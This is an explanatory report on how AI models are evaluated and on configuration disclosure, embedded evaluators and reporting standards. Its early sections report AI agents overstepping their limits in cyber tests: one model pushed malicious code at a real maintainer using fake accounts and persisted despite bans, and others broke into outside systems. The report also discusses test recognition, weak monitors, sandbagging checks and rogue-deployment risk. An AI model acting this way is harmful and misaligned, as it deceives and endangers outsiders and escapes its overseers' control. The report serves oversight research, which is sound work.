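In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The model had first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

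UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Anthropic says it is standard to run cyber evaluations without these filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it look as if the task could only be completed by breaking the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also exceeded its limits in some runs where the instructions were sufficient.

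Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That interval is too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The table applies the first two steps of the procedure to the two products with these weights.

| Condition in the test | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 as sold | Likely effect of any difference on the rate of attacks |
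|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters off | On | Off | Down for Fable 5, none for Mythos 5 |
| Open internet | Customer decides | Customer decides | Down if the customer restricts it |
| Very hard cyber task, sometimes with a faulty prompt | Mostly other work | Mostly defensive security work | Probably down |
| No specific ban on using the internet or deceiving people | Varies | Varies | Down with a clear ban |
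| Agent had to create its own accounts | May already have accounts | May already have accounts | Up |

### What the incident shows about the weights

The incident proves that Mythos 5 can behave this way, and no difference in configuration changes that. To find out whether it tends to, UK AISI ran the follow-up experiments introduced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). They took place in simulations, so nothing the models did reached the internet.

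Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They started from the summary of earlier work that an agent receives when its conversation grows too long, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

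The 100 new scenarios tested whether the problem went beyond this one case. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its 500 runs, five per scenario, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The uncertainty in the Mythos 5 figure would be about 4 percentage points either way if the runs were independent, and about 10 if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way. Even with the larger margin, the tendency is real in tasks of this kind.

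Even if Mythos 5 attacked because it took its targets for part of a simulation, it wouldn't necessarily behave better outside a test. In the original incident, it did refer to real people as "personas", but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for thinking it was in a simulation were often invalid. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was artificial, though many human programmers use them. Models also sometimes reason that they are in a simulation during real work, which OpenAI observed in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

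The exact rate is much less likely to carry over. The scenarios all involved cyber challenges and began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers offer no evidence about other kinds of work. Rates can also vary widely between simulations. In a separate Anthropic assessment, eWeek reports, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In UK AISI's scenarios, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. The newer model did better in both tests, but neither result can be used to predict how often a customer's agent would do something similar. Anthropic gave the same warning about its own test.

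### What it shows about Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it probably has the same tendency wherever its filters don't intervene. Anthropic's system card for the two models applies this reasoning to a more favourable result, reporting how well "Mythos 5 (and by extension Fable 5)" resists malicious attacks on its agents. If shared weights are a good reason to extend that result to Fable 5, they are also a reason to extend UK AISI's, provided evaluators account for the filters in both cases.

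The filters would probably interrupt many such attacks, since they flagged almost every attempt at ExploitBench and an agent trying to break into a network does similar work. However, Anthropic built them mainly to stop people from misusing the model. A filter designed to detect exploits may not flag an agent that opens an account or writes a persuasive email, and the filters might not trigger at all during a task unrelated to cybersecurity.

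A flagged task may also continue with Opus 4.8, which is less prone to these attacks but still had an 8% rate in the scenarios. That rate may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the conversation length limit before the test was due to end.

Fable 5 was not among the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, so its rate could be close to zero or much higher. Running the same scenarios through its public endpoint would give a better estimate. A small sample could be enough if the filters have a large effect. If they reduced the rate from 60% to 10%, for example, 50 runs of each model on unrelated scenarios would measure the 50-point difference to within about 16 points. The evaluator would need to record the step at which a filter intervened, because stopping an agent after it has deceived somebody is less useful than stopping it before. Until someone runs this test, there is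 no justification for claiming either that Fable 5 attacks outsiders in 60% of runs or that the filters prevent this behaviour.

### What it shows for Mythos 5 customers

UK AISI stressed that the tested configurations were not commercially available. This is less reassuring than it sounds for Mythos 5 customers, because the model ships without the filters built into Fable 5, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out. The most obvious difference between the test and the product therefore does not apply to these customers, and their tasks may resemble UK AISI's.

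Some customers could even face a higher risk than in the test. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, rather than the harm. A company that gives its agent working accounts removes some of those obstacles. But a customer who sets solvable tasks and limits network access avoids much of what led to the incident.

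Customers can't count on monitoring to catch what remains. Anthropic concluded that the monitor it runs on finished transcripts would probably have missed a separate Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A written ban helps but isn't enough, as the 3 attacks in 25 runs show. Blocking the agent's access to outside systems works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Customers can also repeat part of UK AISI's test in a sealed copy of their own environment, including some tasks that have no permitted solution.

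Switching to a newer model may help, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of the improvement will carry over to the released product. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the newer Claude models. Customers should benefit from the improvement if it comes from training, but it could disappear in ordinary use if it comes from recognising tests.

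Later versions have not settled the question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked the model's awareness of testing to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Evaluators could estimate this by running matched scenarios with more and fewer signs of a test. If the rate of attacks stays low as the signs disappear, the improvement is more likely to reach customers.

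## Testing from inside the company

An endpoint test starts with a version the developer has chosen to serve. The evaluator can't see how the company's staff used the model before then, whether the company monitored that use, or what happened in training. The evaluator also can't check most of what the developer says about the tested version from outside. In 2026, evaluators began to work inside the companies to answer such questions.

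### What happens before an endpoint exists

A company's strongest model may have no public endpoint. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, includes an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, so an outsider who tested Mythos 5 that month did not test the most capable model in use at the company.

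Models can also do harm before their release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cyber tests that had internet access by mistake. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, shortly before that model's launch. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case. The company came across it in August while collecting material for METR, then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Someone testing the released Opus 4.6 might have noticed a tendency to get into other systems, but could not have learned that an early version had already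 done so.

Reviewers with inside access can also find mistakes in a developer's evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an internal survey about model use. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on later evidence that included its own tests of the model.

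### The case against relying on the final checkpoint

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for not relying on tests of the final checkpoint. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release; for example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research adds that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

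GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a longer argument the same month. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the danger from a company's own agents depends on their tasks, permissions and oversight. The developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but they would struggle to verify it, and it would soon be out of date. People on site can also question the staff who run a system and notice when the documents don't match what they observe.

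These arguments are convincing for risks inside the company, though Apollo Research has an interest in the answer because it does this kind of work. They apply much less to the released product. Endpoint tests also have some value for internal risks. For example, UK AISI's experiments on whether Mythos 5 attacks outsiders measured a tendency that matters to Anthropic's own staff too. Models can still recognise tests when evaluators work inside the company, but embedded evaluators can read records of real work as well as run artificial scenarios.

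### METR's report on four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

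METR assessed the companies rather than a particular model, asking whether their internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked separately at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. A benchmark score alone could not support this conclusion, because the agents' opportunities depend on the company where they run.

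The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without the public knowing, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report isn't useful for ranking them.

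### How inside evidence changed METR's view of Anthropic

METR's access at Anthropic has varied from one review to the next. For a review in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the August report. They called their review relatively lightweight and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month.

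The evaluators thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

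The withheld evidence therefore changed the reason for the conclusion more than the conclusion itself. The reason matters because if the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, that reason will stop holding as they improve, whereas good monitoring might continue to protect against stronger models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's publication check.

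METR then used extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In June, Anthropic had said that METR's outside test of Mythos 5 was consistent with Anthropic's own finding that the model was below the threshold. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic had updated the threshold in the meantime and the July models included Model 2. But an evaluator can't measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research by giving tasks to one model.

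METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from inside the company that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

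### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and compared the team to the examiners who work inside banks. The team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

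A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research and Transluce set out their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes details of others' terms.

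| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the developer may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team does | Its risk assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | Sensitive non-public information; METR can say whether this mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring records | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
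| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal; selected alignment tests and transcripts | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
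| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |

Some of these terms limit what the evaluators can publish. Transluce's public report can't include problems it finds only in an internal model, but its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

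The new terms still give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's usual contracts did. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and its sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

### Objections to embedded evaluation

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

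Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. It can publish a warning, but it can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, as a regulator with legal powers might. METR can still disagree with its host, and its reviews in October and November publicly criticised Anthropic. It raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but money can't replace access if a company withdraws it.

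The four groups at OpenAI also differ in how independent they are. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and need protection from retaliation. It also calls for several organisations with different expertise, so that it would matter less if one evaluator were close to a company.

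Developers worry about security because people on site see more secrets, some by accident. Charnock and colleagues reply that remote access is also risky, since the developer may have to send credentials over the internet. The theft of one of METR's keys in 2026 gives this some support, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Company-managed devices, supervision and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce the risk of leaks.

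These precautions do less to reduce legal risk. A court could order evaluators to hand over what they found, so a company that volunteers for inspection may be worse off than one that refuses. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an inspection that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

Inspections also take a lot of work. At five minutes each, reading all 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search would take 11,750 hours, or about a year for a team of six. Evaluators therefore have to sample the transcripts or use AI to help. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved.

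Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to its narrow scope. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who noted that nobody gets access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point, saying its access is not comparable to an employee's.

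A narrow assessment can still be useful if readers know its limits. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it harder to mistake an unexamined area for a safe one. Charnock and colleagues would also require the developer to give evaluators a specific reason for each refusal.

They also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with only sensitive information redacted and a note on whether the redactions affect the conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable if attackers could exploit a finding, but models and safeguards change within weeks, so after a long delay the public could be reading about a system that no longer exists.

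### Which questions inside access can settle

Embedded evaluators could answer many of the questions that an endpoint leaves open, provided that the agreement covers the relevant records:

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Did outside testers receive the checkpoint that shipped? | Inside |
| What training, merging or compression came after the test? | Inside |
| How many variants did the developer test, and how did it choose one? | Inside |
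| How did it make the helpful-only variant? | Inside |
| How do staff and internal agents use unreleased models? | Inside |
| Do the app, the programming interface and other companies' clouds give the same answers? | The public product |
| How long do the safeguards hold against an attacker with an ordinary account? | The public product |
| Has the product changed since its release? | Both: internal records for the cause, repeated tests for the effect |

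An evaluator who reads the deployment settings knows what the developer meant to serve, but users may get something different, as happened during Anthropic's serving faults in 2025. A host outside the company may also use different settings. OpenAI's first agreements focus on training and internal use, so they don't replace tests of ChatGPT or Codex.

Embedded and outside evaluators could also work together to check which checkpoint an endpoint serves. Outside testers have to take the developer's word for which one it served on the first day. An embedded evaluator could confirm the identity of the final checkpoint and collect reference answers from it. Outsiders could then compare those answers with the public endpoint's, using the statistical test by Gao and colleagues, without needing the weights.

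## Recording and reporting the tested configuration

Readers can interpret a score only if they know which configuration produced it. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR did not specify which GPT-5 it had tested, although OpenAI used the name for five models and a "pro" setting. Lucas Sato of METR later explained in an online comment that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that it would have been good to specify this.

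### A record for each configuration

Evaluators can fill in the record below as they work, and readers can ask for it. The last column gives the mistake that a missing field is likely to cause.

| Field | What to enter | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | Exact model name or checkpoint label, host, first and last day of testing | Nobody knows which model the score belongs to |
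| Stage of training | Early, near-final or final; any later training, merging or compression | Readers take an unfinished model for the released one |
| Refusal training | Ordinary or helpful-only; subjects the removal covers | Refusal looks like inability |
| System prompt | Full text, or who wrote it and why it is secret | New instructions look like a new model |
| Filters | On or off, version label, subjects covered | The filters' effect looks like the model's behaviour |
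| Routing | Which models could answer, and how often each did | One model gets credit for another's answers |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, token and time budgets, sampling, attempts per task | A small budget looks like a lack of ability |
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools, any changes | A poor scaffold makes a strong model look weak |
| Blocked and cheating runs | Number of each, and the scoring rule | Readers compare scores that follow different rules |
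| Length of access | Working days with each version | A quick look passes for a thorough search |
| Developer's statements | Whatever the developer said that the evaluator could not check | A promise passes for a finding |
| Differences from the product | Each known difference and its likely effect | Readers apply the score to a product nobody tested |
| Who could edit the report | Who reviewed it, what they could remove, what they did remove | Readers can't tell whether an omission was the evaluator's choice |

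An evaluator needs one record per configuration, even when the weights are the same. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, would need at least three records. If the developer changes a filter or a prompt during testing, the evaluator should start a new record.

Empty cells are ambiguous, so it is better to write "none", "unknown" or "confidential". "Filters: unknown" means that some failures may be responses blocked by a filter. "Filters: confidential" means that the evaluator knows what filtering was in place and could take it into account. If a system prompt is confidential, the evaluator can still publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the exact text. Anyone who later obtains the prompt can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches.

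### Two public evaluations in this form

The next table fills in the record for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and UK AISI's cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. "Blank" means the published text gives no answer. Some entries in the UK AISI column have the weaker label "not found" because UK AISI's statement is part of Anthropic's long system card, and a missing detail might appear in another chapter.

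| Field | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI on Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version; labels, test dates and which one METR scored: blank | "Early checkpoints"; labels and test dates: not found |
| Stage of training | Final for one version; blank for the other | Early; later training: blank |
| Refusal training | Absent from the railfree version, by SecureBio's definition; METR does not define the word | Not found |
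| System prompt | Blank | Not found |
| Filters | Blank for the final checkpoint; off in the railfree version, by SecureBio's definition | Not found |
| Routing | Blank | Not found |
| Settings | Blank | A token budget that probably held the model back; other settings: not found |
| Scaffold | ReAct; OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex | Not found |
| Blocked and cheating runs | Cheating scored in three ways; blocked runs: blank | Not found |
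| Length of access | Blank | Not found |
| Developer's statements | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and accounts of internal incidents; the answers themselves: blank | Not found |
| Differences from the product | Blank | Blank |
| Who could edit the report | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it | Anthropic published the statement, with the model's name in square brackets; terms of review: not found |

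METR gives information about cheating and OpenAI's right of approval that readers could not have guessed. The most important gap is in the first row, because results from the final checkpoint and the railfree version support different claims. The two versions may score about the same if the software tasks rarely provoke refusals, but METR published no comparison.

In UK AISI's case, a label for each checkpoint would help most. Anthropic, or an evaluator working inside the company, could then establish how much training separated those checkpoints from the released model. A statement in a developer's document may be too short to include all 13 fields, but the evaluator can publish the record separately. SecureBio already publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

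### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Its full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" (Transluce, *Governance*). The standard covers independence, access and transparency (METR, *Progress Report September-November 2025*, 2025) and comes with a checklist. METR's staff contributed to it and SecureBio helped develop it, so evaluators had a large part in writing the rules for their own work. In September 2026, the Forum listed METR, Transluce and SecureBio among the early adopters.

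SecureBio has explained how it meets the AEF-1 standard. It assesses a snapshot as close as possible to the deployed configuration, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and also requests one without filters or safety fine-tuning. Its reports disclose which configurations it had access to for each evaluation, for how long, and with which scaffolds, tools and settings. If the access was insufficient, SecureBio explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. These practices expand on AEF-1, so an evaluator might satisfy the standard with less.

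SecureBio's list does not mention system prompts, routers, the scoring of blocked requests or changes to the product after the test. It does include a general promise to give readers enough detail to interpret the results, which could cover all of these. But a general promise is easier to overlook than a specific item, especially when a testing tool scores blocked requests as failures by default.

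In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises gaps in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest checks. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

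In one case Bak-Coleman describes, an evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, even though the question did not require it. In another case, a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's report about four companies, including OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not show the earlier job. METR had announced the hire in its progress report, but a reader would have had to know to look there.

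AEF-1 also bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. SecureBio has a stricter rule that no AI developer may control its work.

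The objections concern the evaluators more than what they tested. Evaluators could answer most of these objections by extending the last field of the record to cover recent and prospective jobs within a stated period, such as four years.

### What STREAM covers

Unlike AEF-1, which is for evaluators, STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is mainly for developers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drawing on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write up their tests, and outsiders can use it to look for missing details. By October, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) had compared recent model reports with it, arguing that fuller reports would let more experts suggest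 improvements to the tests.

The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so it does not apply to either evaluation in the table above. METR used software tasks, and UK AISI used simulated networks. STREAM also does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of agent behavior, although their results depend even more on the exact filters and instructions. Evaluators could still use a STREAM-style checklist for such tests, but would need to add fields for routing, blocked runs and cheating.

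Developers' own guidance supports some of this disclosure. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, sorts information about biological safety tests into three groups:

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | Models tested, examples of tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods, outline of enhancements to the model |
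| Only selected parties, in private | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The Forum puts information in the public group because it helps science and poses little danger, so a developer that follows the guidance would find it hard to object to the first field of the record. The fields on scaffolds and refusal training are less clear, because what they describe might count as enhancements to the model.

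In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an international network of government institutes had completed its first best-practice guide, meant to support outside evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends starting with the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it should inform. The purpose would fit well at the top of the record, because a configuration that suits one claim may be wrong for another.

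### METR's assurance checklist

Evaluators cannot observe some facts about a model through any endpoint. For GPT-5, METR therefore wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI to respond to them. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

METR had to redact the checklist's specific wording from its GPT-5 report, but it published a similar one two months later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces ten assumptions about Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. They include the following:

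- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Otherwise, a low score might say little about what the weights could do after further training.
- Monitoring had not caught any checkpoint, including early ones, doing badly on purpose.
- Anthropic had not altered the reasoning traces or penalised the model for incriminating thoughts. Without this assurance, clean reasoning is weak evidence of good intentions.
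- METR's access was good enough to get about the best performance that anyone had seen inside the company.
- The model had no ability that depended on a tool, format or setting unknown to METR.

METR also tried to make false answers harder to give. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the responses, so that someone who knew an answer was false could object. It then got permission to interview staff who had not seen the responses, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat. METR had completed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

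Anthropic changed one of its answers after METR asked for details. It had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When it investigated further, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its risk report. METR could not have discovered this by sending requests to the model. Follow-up questions are valuable because a developer's first answer can be wrong even when the developer has no intention to deceive.

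Signing an answer does not verify it. METR could not check most of Anthropic's answers or publish them, so readers have to trust METR's account of them. The published checklist also has no question about whether the tested version is the one that will be released. This mattered little for models already in use, but for an unreleased model, an evaluator could add three assumptions: that the tested checkpoint is final, that the developer has disclosed every filter and instruction on the endpoint, and that neither will change before the release.

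### How developers' review limits a report

Evaluators usually get confidential information only after signing a nondisclosure agreement, and the developer then reads the report before publication. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had worked under the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Anthropic reviewed METR's assessment of its 2025 risk report and changed nothing.

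Developers have good reasons to want this review. Anthropic redacted parts of that risk report to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive details, such as how it filters training data. METR agreed that the redacted passages fit those reasons and that competitors could plausibly have benefited from them. METR also thinks the arrangement helps evaluators, because a developer that trusts them to keep secrets can tell them more.

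But confidentiality can remove details that belong in the record. METR judged only two sets of redactions in Anthropic's report to be material to its assessment, and both concerned differences between models. One covered an estimate of how much more effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The other covered how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which readers need to know before applying a finding about one to the other. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had shared the estimate with METR, along with some details of how the two versions differed, so readers could at least see what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

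Redactions to the GPT-5 report also removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. A developer can still influence a report without editing it, because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model may soften a criticism before the developer reads the draft. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has no remedy for this, and a record of who could edit the report would not reveal it.

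Evaluators can still narrow what a reviewer may remove. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and it indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. In its letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks for a time limit on redaction. Evaluators can also repeat the main tests on the public product after release. METR may freely publish any part of its Sol evaluation that relies only on information now public, so results from a public endpoint should need no approval.

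### Naming the tested version in the result

Most readers will see one sentence from a report and never open the record. That sentence can include the most important fields if its subject is the version the evaluator tested and it states the condition most likely to change the result. The vague sentences below are invented. The first also mistakes a time horizon, which is measured in human working time, for how long a model can work.

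| Vague | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol can work by itself for 11 hours. | GPT-5.6 Sol, in a version that METR did not specify, had an estimated 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours on METR's software tasks in the ReAct scaffold, with detected cheating counted as failure. |
| Claude Mythos 5 can't attack industrial systems. | Early checkpoints of Claude Mythos 5 did not complete UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system within the test's token budget. |
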